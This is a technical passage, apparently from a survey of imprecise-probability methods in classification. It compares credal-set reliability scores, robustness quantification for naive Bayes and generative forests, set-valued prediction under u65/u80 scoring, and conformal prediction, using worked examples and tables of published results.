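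## A single label with a reliability score taken from the set

A third group of methods predicts a single class and uses a set of distributions only to score how reliable that prediction is. A hospital, for example, could use the scores to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check first. Some of these methods build a credal set from the differing outputs of an ensemble and measure its size. Others, known as robustness quantification, measure how far a set around the learned distribution can grow before the predicted class changes. On ordinary test data, neither approach has a large general advantage over scores from precise classifiers, although robustness values clearly beat the posterior probability for one type of forest.

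Researchers usually judge such scores with accuracy-rejection curves. They sort the test cases by score, reject the least reliable ones, and calculate the accuracy on the rest. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the 20 cases with the worst scores include 15 of its 20 errors. Rejecting those 20 raises its accuracy to 75/80, or about 94%, whereas rejecting 20 at random would leave it near 80%. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

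### Reweighting the trees of a forest

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) compared Bayesian and credal scores for random forests. Both scores weight each tree by its likelihood, the probability the tree gives to the training data. The Bayesian version gives each of the M trees the same prior weight, 1/M, and produces one averaged distribution. The credal version lets each prior weight vary between 1/(δM) and δ/M, which produces a set of averaged distributions.

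Shaker and Hüllermeier used ten trees and δ = 2, so each tree's prior weight could range from 0.05 to 0.20. Suppose all ten trees fit the training data equally well, nine give class A a probability of 0.9, and the tenth gives it 0.1. The Bayesian average is 0.82, and the credal interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86. A credal set containing every mixture of the ten trees would give a much wider interval, from 0.1 to 0.9.

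However, trees seldom fit equally well, and the likelihood multiplies one probability for every training example. If one tree gives each true class 1.05 times the probability that another tree gives it, its likelihood over 200 examples is about 17,000 times as large. At δ = 2, the prior weights of two trees can differ by a factor of 4 at most. One tree can therefore get almost all the weight in every distribution in the set, and the set will then be narrow even if the trees disagree.

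### Entropy and Hartley measures

The Bayesian score for total uncertainty is the entropy of the trees' averaged distribution. The average entropy of the trees' individual distributions measures aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total gives the score for epistemic uncertainty, which is zero if all the trees predict the same distribution.

The upper entropy of a credal set, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in it, measures total uncertainty. There are two common ways to divide this total. One takes the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric part and the remainder as the epistemic part. The other takes the generalised Hartley measure as the epistemic part and the remainder as the aleatoric part.

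Ralph Hartley's original measure (1928) gives log₂ k to a list of k possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached. The generalised version first turns the lower probabilities into masses on groups of classes, like those of a belief function, and then calculates

GH = Σ m(S) log₂ |S|,

where m(S) is the mass on group S and |S| is the number of classes in it. Take the earlier credal set made from the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The lower probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The event "A or C" has a lower probability of 0.7, which exceeds the sum for A and C by 0.2, so that group gets a mass of 0.2. In the same way, "B or C" gets 0.1, and the other groups of two or three classes get nothing. Each group of two contributes its mass times log₂ 2, or 1, so the measure is 0.3.

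| Scores for the example, in bits | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, equal weights | 1.498 | 1.434 | 0.064 |
| Upper and lower entropy | 1.541 | 1.295 | 0.246 |
| Upper entropy and Hartley measure | 1.541 | 1.241 | 0.300 |

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested these scores on UCI datasets, averaging over 100 random train-test splits. For total uncertainty, the Bayesian and credal curves were practically indistinguishable. The Hartley measure seemed better than the Bayesian score for epistemic uncertainty, and the lower entropy seemed better for aleatoric uncertainty. Both credal scores obtained by subtraction did poorly. The paper shows curves for five datasets and describes the others as very similar, but it gives no significance tests.

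Subtracting the lower entropy from the upper entropy can give a misleading reliability score, even for intervals of equal width. If the probability of class A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the upper entropy is 1 bit and the lower entropy is 0.97, a difference of only 0.03. If it lies between 0 and 0.2, the difference is 0.72. Rejecting cases by this difference would remove the second case first, although class B has a probability of at least 0.8 under every distribution in its set. The Hartley measure is 0.2 in both cases, which is sensible as a measure of missing knowledge but ignores that the first prediction is much more likely to be wrong.

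### Why volume fails with several classes

Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, find that the volume of a credal set measures epistemic uncertainty well for two classes, where it is the length of an interval. With three classes, a set can be a line segment, which has zero area even when it allows very different probabilities. In the earlier example, A and B have a fixed ratio of 3:2 and C can be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, so the set has zero area despite the uncertainty about C.

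The problem is worse for ensembles. Mixtures of ten distributions span at most nine dimensions, while the space of distributions over 26 letters has 25. A credal set made from ten trees therefore has zero volume for every letter the forest classifies, whether or not the trees agree.

When the volume is positive, it is very sensitive to where the set's boundary lies. Shrinking a set by 5% in every direction removes about 10% of its volume when there are three classes, but 72% when there are 26. Sale and colleagues consider this a serious problem because setting the boundary of a credal set is usually "quite an arbitrary task".

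### Distances between distributions

González-García and colleagues replace entropy and volume with distances. Their main version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It leads to three simple measures:

- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the range, over the set, of 1 minus the probability of the most probable class.
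- Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between two distributions in the set.

In the three-model example, total uncertainty is 0.6, because A has the highest lower probability, 0.4. Aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The second and third models are farthest apart, at a distance of 0.3, so epistemic uncertainty is half that, 0.15. Finding the largest distance in a finite ensemble requires only comparing its members in pairs, whereas the upper entropy requires numerical optimisation for each object and the Hartley measure requires a calculation over every group of classes.

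González-García and colleagues tested the measures on 64 datasets from the KEEL repository. They built each credal set from ten random forests with different settings, each of which supplied one distribution. The table gives the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve, in per cent, and the average time to calculate the epistemic score for a whole test set.

| Datasets and measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Time for epistemic score |
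|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 classes (59), entropy | 88.4 | 89.2 | 79.5 | 9.3 s |
| Up to 10 classes (59), Hartley | uses upper entropy | 83.8 | 87.1 | 8.7 s |
| Up to 10 classes (59), distance | 88.6 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 0.004 s |
| More than 10 classes (5), entropy | 90.6 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 11.7 s |
| More than 10 classes (5), distance | 91.0 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 0.018 s |

The distance measures match or beat the others, except that the Hartley measure is marginally better for epistemic uncertainty. They are also hundreds or thousands of times faster for total and epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they only equal the lower entropy and take longer to calculate (0.32 seconds instead of 0.001 on the datasets with up to ten classes). The scores obtained by subtraction again do worst. But the best results in every group come from the aleatoric scores, which depend mainly on the most confident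 forest and hardly at all on the width of the set. The experiment also lacks the simplest baseline, the average of the ten forests' probabilities. It therefore supports using distances to summarise a credal set, but it does not show that the set ranks predictions better than one distribution.

One bad ensemble member can ruin the distance scores. González-García and colleagues added a model that always predicted the same class with certainty to an ensemble of image classifiers. Every other class then had a lower probability of zero, and total uncertainty was close to 1 for nearly all images, even those on which the other models confidently agreed. The few images with less uncertainty were those for which the other models gave some probability to the bad model's class. When images were rejected for high total or epistemic uncertainty, accuracy fell as more were rejected. Shaker and Hüllermeier's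 reweighting gives some protection because it limits each tree's prior weight and gives little weight to trees that fit the training data badly.

### From a set back to one cautious distribution

A user who worries about rare disasters may need a cautious probability more than a separate uncertainty score. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) convert each credal set into a single distribution designed to limit the worst losses. They measure these losses with conditional value-at-risk, the average of the largest losses, such as the worst 5%.

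To reduce this average, a classifier ignores losses below a threshold v and tries to reduce the rest. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and v is 0.5. Giving the likely class a probability of 0.61 already brings its loss down to 0.5, so any further increase has no benefit. The rest, 0.39, goes to the unlikely class to make a surprise less costly. This calculation needs the true probabilities, and errors in small probabilities matter most. Löhr and colleagues therefore choose the distribution p with the smallest worst-case value of

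E_q[max(loss(p, Y) − v, 0)],

where Y is the true class and q ranges over the credal set. When the average covers all losses instead of only the worst, and the loss is logarithmic, the solution is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. That is the distribution credal trees use to choose their splits. For two classes, an interval of 0.6 to 0.9 becomes 0.6.

The method's credal set comes from a neural network's internal representation of the training data. The set is larger when fewer training examples lie near the new object, so its size measures the scarcity of data more directly than the size of a tree leaf does. In tests on tissue images with increasing corruption, the method's conditional value-at-risk was no higher than that of the alternatives at any level of corruption, but its average loss was slightly higher on clean or lightly corrupted images.

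Löhr and colleagues also simulated a car that can take a short route through three hazardous cells or a longer, safe one. The short route leads to a crash on about 27% of drives. A risk-averse planner that used observed frequencies took the short route while its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the probability of a crash as zero. The credal planner never crashed. A precise planner with Bayes-Laplace smoothing would have been a useful comparison, since after five observations without a crash it would estimate the probability of a crash in the next observation as 1/7.

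### Growing the set until the label changes

All the methods so far require the user to choose the size of the credal set, through s, c, δ or the choice of ensemble. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, argue that there is no good way to choose it, because the right size depends on how far the learned distribution is from the true one, which nobody knows. They instead ask how large the error in the learned distribution could be without changing the prediction.

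One method starts with a set that contains only the learned distribution and gradually enlarges it. The robustness value is the size at which the set first includes a distribution under which the predicted class is no longer the single most probable one. The method needs a generative classifier, such as naive Bayes, which models the joint probability of class and features. It therefore doesn't apply directly to an ordinary random forest, which models only the class probabilities given the features.

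In the simplest version, called global contamination, a share 1 − ε of the learned distribution stays in place and any other distribution can replace the remaining ε. Let a be the joint probability of the predicted class and the observed features, and b the joint probability of the closest rival and the same features. The most damaging replacement puts all of ε on the rival class with exactly these features. The two joint probabilities become

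(1 − ε)a and (1 − ε)b + ε.

They are equal when (1 − ε)(a − b) = ε. Writing D for the gap a − b and solving for ε gives the robustness value

ε = D/(1 + D).

Suppose one patient's features have joint probabilities of 0.03 with class A and 0.01 with class B, the only two classes. Another patient's features are rarer, with joint probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001. The posterior probability of A is 0.75 for both patients. But D, the difference between the joint probabilities, is 0.02 for the first and 0.002 for the second, so their robustness values are about 0.020 and 0.002. Contaminating 0.2% of the distribution is enough to overturn the second prediction, while overturning the first takes almost ten times as much.

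The gap D equals the probability of the observed features multiplied by the difference between the two highest posterior probabilities. Global robustness therefore penalises unusual objects, which makes sense if the classifier has learned little about them. But it also penalises objects whose unusual features are irrelevant to the classification. If 10% of patients come in at the weekend, and the day is unrelated to their diagnosis or other features, recording it makes D one-ninth as large for a weekend patient as for an otherwise identical weekday patient.

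With robustness quantification, the user doesn't have to choose one credal set but must still decide how the set grows, since different kinds of growth can rank predictions differently. A user who wants to accept or reject predictions also needs a cut-off. Accepting only predictions with robustness values above 0.01 gives the same result as fixing the contamination at 0.01 and accepting a prediction only when the credal classifier returns one class. A ranking is enough if the hospital only wants doctors to check the least reliable 10% of diagnoses.

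The values also don't directly measure how much data the classifier had. If a classifier uses no features and estimates probabilities from class counts, counts of 3:1 and 300:100 both give D = 0.5 and a robustness value of 1/3. The IDM distinguishes these cases by giving wider intervals for the smaller counts. Detavernier and De Bock accept this limitation because they want to measure how much error a prediction can tolerate rather than how much error is likely. In their synthetic tests with small or shifted training sets, robustness still ranked predictions better than standard uncertainty scores did.

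Gaussian discriminant analysis is generative, but global contamination does not work with its continuous features. The contaminating distribution could put all its probability on the exact observed measurements, where its density would be infinite, so every prediction would have a robustness value of zero. One could instead enlarge the box of class means by increasing c. In the earlier one-feature example with four training examples per class, the label for an object at 0.4 stops being certain when c reaches 1.6. With 40 examples per class, c would have to reach 16, so this version of the score would account for the amount of data.

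### Local robustness for naive Bayes

Global contamination can concentrate on one exact combination of features, which a naive Bayes model usually cannot do. The local version keeps the assumption that features are independent within each class, and contaminates the class probabilities and each feature's probabilities separately. The worst case multiplies every probability used for the predicted class by 1 − ε. Each probability p used for the rival becomes (1 − ε)p + ε. After division by the common powers of 1 − ε, the robustness value for a rival class c is the solution of

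(P(c) + t) × Π (P(f_i | c) + t) = P(predicted class, f), where t = ε/(1 − ε).

Here f is the full list of observed features and f_i is the value of feature i. If there are several rivals, we use the smallest solution. The left side rises steadily with ε, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

Suppose A and B are equally common, and the first patient has two features with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 under A and 0.1 and 0.2 under B. This gives the same joint probabilities as before, 0.03 and 0.01, and a local robustness value of 0.076. If the first feature's probability is instead 0.03 under A and 0.01 under B, the joint probabilities are 0.003 and 0.001, and the local value is 0.017. The rarer feature still reduces robustness, but by a factor of about five instead of ten. Robustness falls because the feature's probability under B is only 0.01,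 which even slight contamination can more than double.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, extend the method to other ways of enlarging the set. Each probability q can change by up to δ with total variation distance, or by up to √(δq(1 − q)) with chi-squared divergence, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The chi-squared limit has the same form as the standard error of a proportion, √(q(1 − q)/n), so it allows larger changes where sampling error would also be larger. However, it uses the same δ for common classes and for rare ones, which have fewer training examples.

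### Generative forests

A generative forest extends decision trees to model the features as well as the class. Each leaf has a class distribution and a simple distribution for each feature, and the two branches of a split have weights that sum to 1. The joint probability of a class and a list of feature values is the weighted sum over all leaves, averaged over the trees. In 2020, Correia, Peharz and de Campos calculated robustness values for these forests by contaminating the branch weights. The 2026 method allows any kind of change to these weights but keeps the leaf distributions and the equal weights of the trees fixed.

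For each rival class, the algorithm checks whether the prediction is robust at a given δ:

1. In each leaf, subtract the rival's probability from that of the predicted class, and multiply the result by the leaf's probabilities for the observed features.
2. At each split, take the weighted average of the two branches, giving as much weight as δ allows to the branch with the lower value.
3. Average the resulting values over the trees.

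The prediction is robust if the final value is positive for every rival class. The algorithm then searches for the smallest δ at which this fails. Each split needs only one simple formula, so the algorithm doesn't have to test every combination of weights.

For example, a forest might have two equally weighted trees, each with one split and two branches of weight 0.5. The leaf containing the object has a value of 0.08 in the first tree and −0.04 in the second, and the other leaves give the object's features a probability of 0. The trees contribute 0.04 and −0.02, and their average makes the predicted class more probable by 0.01. Contamination can lower the first tree's weight to 0.5(1 − δ) and raise the second tree's to 0.5(1 − δ) + δ. At δ = 1/3, these weights are 1/3 and 2/3, the weighted contributions cancel, and the prediction stops being robust.

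If the trees in this example agreed, changing the branch weights could shrink the predicted class's lead but not reverse it. More generally, if an object's features have positive probability only in its own leaf of each tree, and no tree favours a rival class, the contamination value is 1, the highest possible. This holds however few training examples are in those leaves, so robustness in a generative forest has the same limitation as other scores based on disagreement.

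### Results on ordinary data

Detavernier and De Bock (2026) ran their experiments on 11 UCI datasets with 323 to 3,000 examples, after removing all continuous features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests of 25 trees, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table gives the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve for six of the nine scores. The two ensemble scores come from ten extra classifiers, each trained on a bootstrap sample.

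| Score | Naive Bayes | Generative forest |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, contamination | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Robustness, total variation | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Robustness, chi-squared | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| Posterior probability of predicted class | 0.879 | 0.842 |
| Total entropy from ensemble | 0.882 | 0.871 |
| Epistemic part of ensemble entropy | 0.877 | 0.877 |

For naive Bayes the scores hardly differ, and the paper draws no conclusion about which is best. Robustness has the practical advantage of requiring only the original classifier, whereas the ensemble scores require ten more classifiers.

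For generative forests, robustness is clearly better than the posterior probability at identifying reliable predictions. When the researchers rejected the 90% of cases with the lowest total variation robustness, accuracy on the rest was 90.5%. Using the posterior to reject the same share gave only 81.4%, lower than the 83.8% it gave after rejecting 10%. The forest's most confident predictions were not its most accurate, probably because the leaf distributions are unsmoothed, so a leaf with just two examples, both of one class, gives that class a probability of 1. Testing the posterior from a forest with smoothed leaves would show how much of the advantage of robustness comes from correcting bad probability estimates.

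### Combining robustness with the posterior

A robustness value that is no better than the posterior on its own can still be useful if it identifies different errors. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, tested this with naive Bayes on 14 classification problems. They ranked the test cases by posterior probability and by robustness, then took a weighted average of the two ranks. For each problem, they chose the weight that worked best on the training data. The averages and counts below come from the paper's individual results.

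| Score | Average area | Better than posterior | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.880 | | | |
| Global robustness | 0.821 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Local robustness | 0.878 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Posterior and global robustness | 0.884 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Posterior and local robustness | 0.884 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Global robustness is unreliable on its own. On heart-scan data with 22 features, its area was 0.574, compared with 0.946 for the posterior. With many features, the probability of the exact combination observed can vary enormously between patients, and this variation may obscure differences in the posterior.

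Combining robustness with the posterior helps a little on average. About 85% of the gain from local robustness comes from two problems, one on solar flares and one on student grades. The paper does not mention repeating the random splits, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A small difference in area can still matter at a particular rejection rate. On the breast cancer data, adding global robustness raised the area only from 0.9968 to 0.9978, but at a rejection rate of 10% it removed more than half of the remaining errors.

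Robustness values can therefore add information to the posterior, but this information comes from the learned distribution, not from new evidence about how wrong that distribution might be. Global robustness adds the probability of the observed features, which every generative classifier already provides. Combining that probability directly with the posterior, using a weight chosen on the same training data, would test whether the growing credal set is needed. The comparison is less simple for local robustness, which also depends on how the probability is divided among the individual features.

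## The case that one distribution is enough

Most of the experiments compared so far required the precise classifier to return one label, but a classifier with a single distribution can also return several classes if the user decides how much a correct set of each size is worth. Supporters of this approach argue that good probability estimates and a scoring rule then make a credal set unnecessary. For two classes, a suitably smoothed distribution exactly reproduces the decisions of one kind of credal classifier. The usual reply is that a single class probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A third approach, conformal prediction, provides a guarantee that the other two don't.

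### The reject option and the best set

The simplest way for a precise classifier to abstain is the reject option, which Corani and Antonucci (2012) describe for two classes in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*. A correct label has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of d, which is between 0 and 1/2. Returning the most probable class, with probability p, has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject the case when p is below 1 − d. For example, if the loss from a doctor's review is a fifth of the loss from a wrong diagnosis, the classifier should refer a patient to the doctor whenever the most probable diagnosis has a probability below 0.8.

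With more than two classes, the classifier can also return some of them. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient set-valued prediction in multi-class classification*, let g(k) be the credit for a correct set of k classes, with no credit for a set that misses the true class. The expected score of a set S of k classes is then

g(k) × P(S),

where P(S) is the sum of the probabilities of its members. The reject option is the special case in which the classifier can return only one class or all of them.

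The classifier needs to check only one set of each size, as with the averaging rule for cautious forests. All sets of the same size get the same credit, so the best one contains the most probable classes. The table compares these sets for four classes with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

| Set | Total probability | Expected u65 | Expected u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0.50 | **0.500** | 0.500 |
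| Top two | 0.75 | 0.488 | **0.600** |
| Top three | 0.90 | 0.420 | 0.540 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

Mortier and colleagues prove that the search can stop as soon as the expected score falls, provided that each added class increases 1/g(k) by at least as much as the one before. Both u65 and u80 meet this condition. Under discounted accuracy, abstaining never raises a precise classifier's expected score, because the expected score of a set is the average probability of its members, which cannot exceed the probability of the top class.

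They tested the rule on ten collections of images, text and biological sequences, with between 10 and 12,166 classes. Averaged across the collections, the best set scored 80.4% under u65, compared with 80.1% for always returning the top class. The best set averaged 81.5% under u80. The gain under u65 is as small as imprecise LDA's gain over ordinary LDA, although the data were different.

Nguyen and colleagues show where such gains come from. They averaged 100 random runs of a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and applied the precise rule to the result. The most probable class was right for 90.0% of the images. The u65 rule replaced 5% of the correct labels with sets. Of the wrong labels, it replaced 32% with sets that contained the true class and 15% with sets that did not, and it left 53% unchanged. Nearly all the sets were pairs, so the rule raised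 the u65 score by only about half a point. Under u80, the rule returned sets more often, replaced 53% of the wrong labels with sets that contained the true class, and gained about two points. The errors that remained as single labels are a problem for the precise approach, because the network had given the wrong class a much higher probability than any other.

The rule finds the best set for the estimated probabilities, which may be wrong. Mortier and colleagues bound the resulting loss by the total error in those estimates and acknowledge that their framework represents only aleatoric uncertainty. Credal methods are meant to represent that estimation error.

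### Two leaves on which the rules disagree

Two tree leaves show the difference between the approaches. One has 510 examples of class A and 490 of class B, and the other has a single example of A. The credal classifier uses the IDM with s = 2, so it returns A alone only if A leads by at least two examples.

| Leaf (A:B) | Observed share of A | Precise, u65 | Share after add-one smoothing | Smoothed, u65 | Smoothed, u80 | Credal, s = 2 |
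|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510:490 | 0.510 | A and B | 0.510 | A and B | A and B | A |
| 1:0 | 1.000 | A | 0.667 | A | A and B | A and B |
| 2:0 | 1.000 | A | 0.750 | A | A and B | A |
| 500:500 | 0.500 | A and B | 0.500 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 0:0 | none | none | 0.500 | A and B | A and B | A and B |

The precise rule abstains when the classes overlap. In a leaf with 510 examples of class A and 490 of class B, it returns both classes because A's share, 0.51, is below the 0.65 threshold. In a leaf with one example of A and none of B, it returns only A because A's share is 1. The credal rule abstains when data are scarce, so it returns only A in the first leaf and both classes in the second.

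A precise classifier can respond to scarce data without a credal set if it smooths its estimates. The second leaf has only one example, which is too little to justify a probability of 1. Bayes-Laplace (add-one) smoothing reduces the estimate to 2/3, which is below 0.8, so the classifier now abstains under u80. Adding two examples to each class instead of one reduces it to 3/5, so the classifier abstains under u65 as well.

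The credal rule is harder to defend at 510:490, because a user who values a correct pair at 0.65 should prefer the pair to a label that is right about half the time. Corani and Antonucci explain that the usual credal classifier ignores the penalty for rejection, d, so on a very large dataset it will mostly return single labels even if that penalty is small. They propose rejecting a case whenever the lower probability of the most probable class is below 1 − d. With s = 2, that lower probability is 510/1002 = 0.509 in the first leaf and 1/3 in the second, so the revised rule returns both classes in both leaves.

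For a two-class leaf, however, a single distribution can reproduce this revised rule exactly. Write t for the threshold 1 − d, n for the count of the more common class and N for the size of the leaf. The credal rule returns one class when n/(N + s) ≥ t. A precise rule that adds a imaginary examples to each class does so when (n + a)/(N + 2a) ≥ t. Rearranging gives

n ≥ tN + ts for the credal rule, and n ≥ tN + a(2t − 1) for the precise rule.

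The two conditions are the same when a = ts/(2t − 1). With s = 2, this means adding 4.33 examples to each class under u65 and 2.67 under u80.

Defenders of the credal rule can object that the precise rule needs a different prior for each score, whereas the credal rule keeps the same s for both. A smaller penalty for rejection should change what the classifier does, but not what its user believes about the classes. The match is also no longer exact when a forest averages leaves of different sizes. These differences in how the methods work are real, but they do not show that the credal rule makes better decisions.

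### An even split and no data at all

Smoothing cannot distinguish an even split in a large sample from complete ignorance, as Bernard's comparison with the IDM showed. If the user only chooses which classes to return, this makes no difference in the last two leaves in the table, because the smoothed and credal rules all return both classes. It does matter when the user can also collect more data, which would help only in the empty leaf.

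A Bayesian can make this distinction too, by keeping the whole posterior distribution over the long-run share of A and not just its average. One new example of A would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.667 in the empty leaf, but only to 0.5005 in the 500:500 leaf. The Bayesian can therefore calculate that a new example is worth much more in the empty leaf. Löhr and colleagues are right that a single distribution over the classes cannot express epistemic uncertainty, but a distribution over possible class probabilities can.

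The prior remains in dispute. Corani and Antonucci say that a uniform prior expresses indifference between the alternatives, whereas a set of priors expresses ignorance. Someone with no information about a leaf may have no good reason to add one imaginary example per class rather than half an example or two, and in a 1:0 leaf that choice can decide the label. The credal classifier has a similar problem with s, because s = 1 and s = 2 give different answers for the same leaf.

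The IDM also leaves out part of the epistemic uncertainty at 510:490. If the examples are independent draws, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives B a probability of about 26% of being the more common class in the long run. The credal rule nevertheless returns A alone. Löhr and colleagues use a set that does allow for sampling error. It contains every distribution p that satisfies

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α)/e,

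where p̂ is the local estimate, e is the amount of nearby evidence, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The level α sets how much worse than the best estimate a distribution may explain the data. At α = 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence for two classes, the set for a leaf of 510:490 runs from about 0.48 to 0.54. It includes distributions that favour B, so a credal classifier based on it would return both classes.

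### How much a better average can do

A credal set may also improve less on a precise classifier that is already better. Corani and Antonucci tested this with ensembles of models similar to naive Bayes, in which every feature may depend on the class and on one other feature. Combining the models requires a prior weight for each. Corani and Antonucci replaced the uniform prior with a credal set containing all priors that give each model a weight of at least 0.01. Their classifier returned several classes when the choice of prior from this set could change the label.

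With standard Bayesian averaging, the prediction depended on the prior in about 6% of test cases across 40 datasets. The precise ensemble was right on 52% of these cases and 83% of the others. Bayesian averaging tends to give nearly all the weight to one model, so Corani and Antonucci also tried a method that spreads the weights more evenly. The share of cases that depended on the prior fell to about 1%, and the precise ensemble was right on 47% of those, compared with 82% of the rest.

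Both sides can use this result. Changing how the ensemble averages its models removed most of the abstentions, but the credal set still identified a small group of very unreliable predictions. With either averaging method, the credal version scored significantly higher than its precise counterpart under u65 and u80. However, the precise classifiers always had to return one class, and Corani and Antonucci left the comparison with a reject option for future work.

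### One forest, two ways to use it

Nguyen and colleagues make the comparison more direct by building a precise classifier and a credal classifier from the same ensemble. For each object, they find a representative distribution, the one with the smallest total distance to the trees' distributions. With squared Euclidean distance, the representative is the average of those distributions. They then discard a share α of the trees, starting with those farthest from the representative, and form a credal set from all mixtures of the remaining trees' distributions.

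The representative distribution can be used to choose a single label or the set of labels with the highest expected score. The credal classifier uses E-admissibility, which keeps every class that is the most probable under at least one distribution in the credal set. Nguyen and colleagues used forests of 100 trees and ten-fold cross-validation, and chose α by a second cross-validation within the training data. The table gives u65 scores in per cent. The "Precise" column is the one Nguyen and colleagues label NDC, apparently for "nondeterministic classifier", an older name for a classifier that chooses a set by its expected score. The three credal columns use different distances, and the cautious forest is the kind that Zhang, Quost and Masson developed.

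| Dataset (examples, classes) | Precise | Credal, squared distance | Credal, L1 distance | Credal, KL divergence | Cautious forest | Credal, no trees discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli (336, 8) | 85.51 | 86.07 | 85.81 | 87.07 | 84.46 | 43.60 |
| Dermatology (358, 6) | 97.18 | 97.05 | 97.22 | 98.59 | 96.19 | 51.74 |
| Libras (360, 15) | 76.58 | 73.35 | 75.24 | 79.41 | 73.45 | 14.60 |
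| Vowel (990, 11) | 86.63 | 86.35 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 82.68 | 17.75 |
| Wine quality (1,599, 6) | 68.66 | 68.32 | 68.39 | 68.63 | 67.35 | 36.53 |
| Segment (2,300, 7) | 97.17 | 97.12 | 96.99 | 97.64 | 96.73 | 71.00 |
| Mean of the six rows | 85.3 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 39.2 |

The credal classifier with KL divergence beats the precise one on five of the six datasets and by two points on average. With squared distance, it beats it only on ecoli, and with L1 distance the two are about equal. The cautious forest does worse than the precise rule on all six.

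The gain with KL divergence may not come from using a set. KL divergence can also produce a different representative distribution, and the comparison leaves out the precise rule applied to that distribution. The CIFAR-10 tests suggest that this could matter, because switching from squared distance to KL divergence there cut the share of correct labels that the precise u65 rule replaced with sets from 5.1% to 2.5%. The credal classifiers also had a tunable parameter, α, while the precise rule has no such setting.

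The last column gives the results when all 100 trees stay in the set. A class then survives if even one tree makes it the most probable, so the classifier returns far too many classes. It scores 17.8% on vowel, compared with 14.0% for returning all eleven vowels every time. The credal classifier is competitive only after cross-validation has chosen how many trees to discard. The size of the set then depends as much on which predictions score well as on which distributions the evidence allows. Smaller ensembles may need less trimming. In experiments with ten neural networks, *probly* (2026) keeps all ten in the set, but makes its predictions from the representative distribution and uses the set only to measure uncertainty.

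Nguyen and colleagues also used the ensemble to decide which cases to reject. The usual precise score is the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities in the average distribution. Suppose half the trees give three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the other half give (0, 0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the second class wins with a margin of 0.1, although no tree ranks it first. A forest whose trees all give (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) has the same margin. Their score averages the margins of the individual trees and of the representative distribution, counting a tree as zero if it ranks another class first. This score is about 0.001 for the first forest and 0.1 for the second.

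The new score can also be higher when the trees disagree. It is 0.798 if 80 trees are certain of one class and 20 are certain of another, but 0.6 if all 100 trees give those classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, even though the average distribution is the same. To compare the two scores, Nguyen and colleagues changed a quarter of the training labels at random, trained forests on 20% of the data, and tested them on the other 80%. Their 2024 presentation shows the results for two datasets as curves of accuracy against the number of rejections, without summary numbers.

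### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from how often the returned set should contain the true class, which is its coverage. In the common split version, the user trains any classifier on part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. For a target of 90% with 99 calibration examples, the procedure is:

1. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of its true class. A high score means that the true class surprised the classifier.
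2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new object, return every class whose score would not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the method returns every class with a probability of at least 0.2. In the four-class example above, it returns the two most probable classes.

If the new object comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all the scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration examples and the new object carries no information. It does not require accurate probabilities or a large sample. The guarantee no longer applies if patients at a new hospital differ from those in the calibration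 data.

The guarantee is also an average over objects. A method that always covers the 90% of patients with common conditions and never covers the other 10% still has 90% coverage. Coverage alone does not make a set useful, because a poor classifier can reach the target by returning many classes. The table gives u65 scores, in per cent, from Mortier and colleagues.

| Dataset (classes) | Top class | Best set for u65 | Conformal, 90% | Conformal, 99% |
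|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2006 photographs (10) | 90.72 | 91.03 | 89.72 | 87.06 |
| Caltech-256 photographs (256) | 81.46 | 81.90 | 77.10 | 45.43 |
| Proteins (3,485) | 83.07 | 83.30 | 81.18 | 52.44 |
| DMOZ web pages (11,939) | 40.41 | 41.14 | 2.55 | 1.39 |

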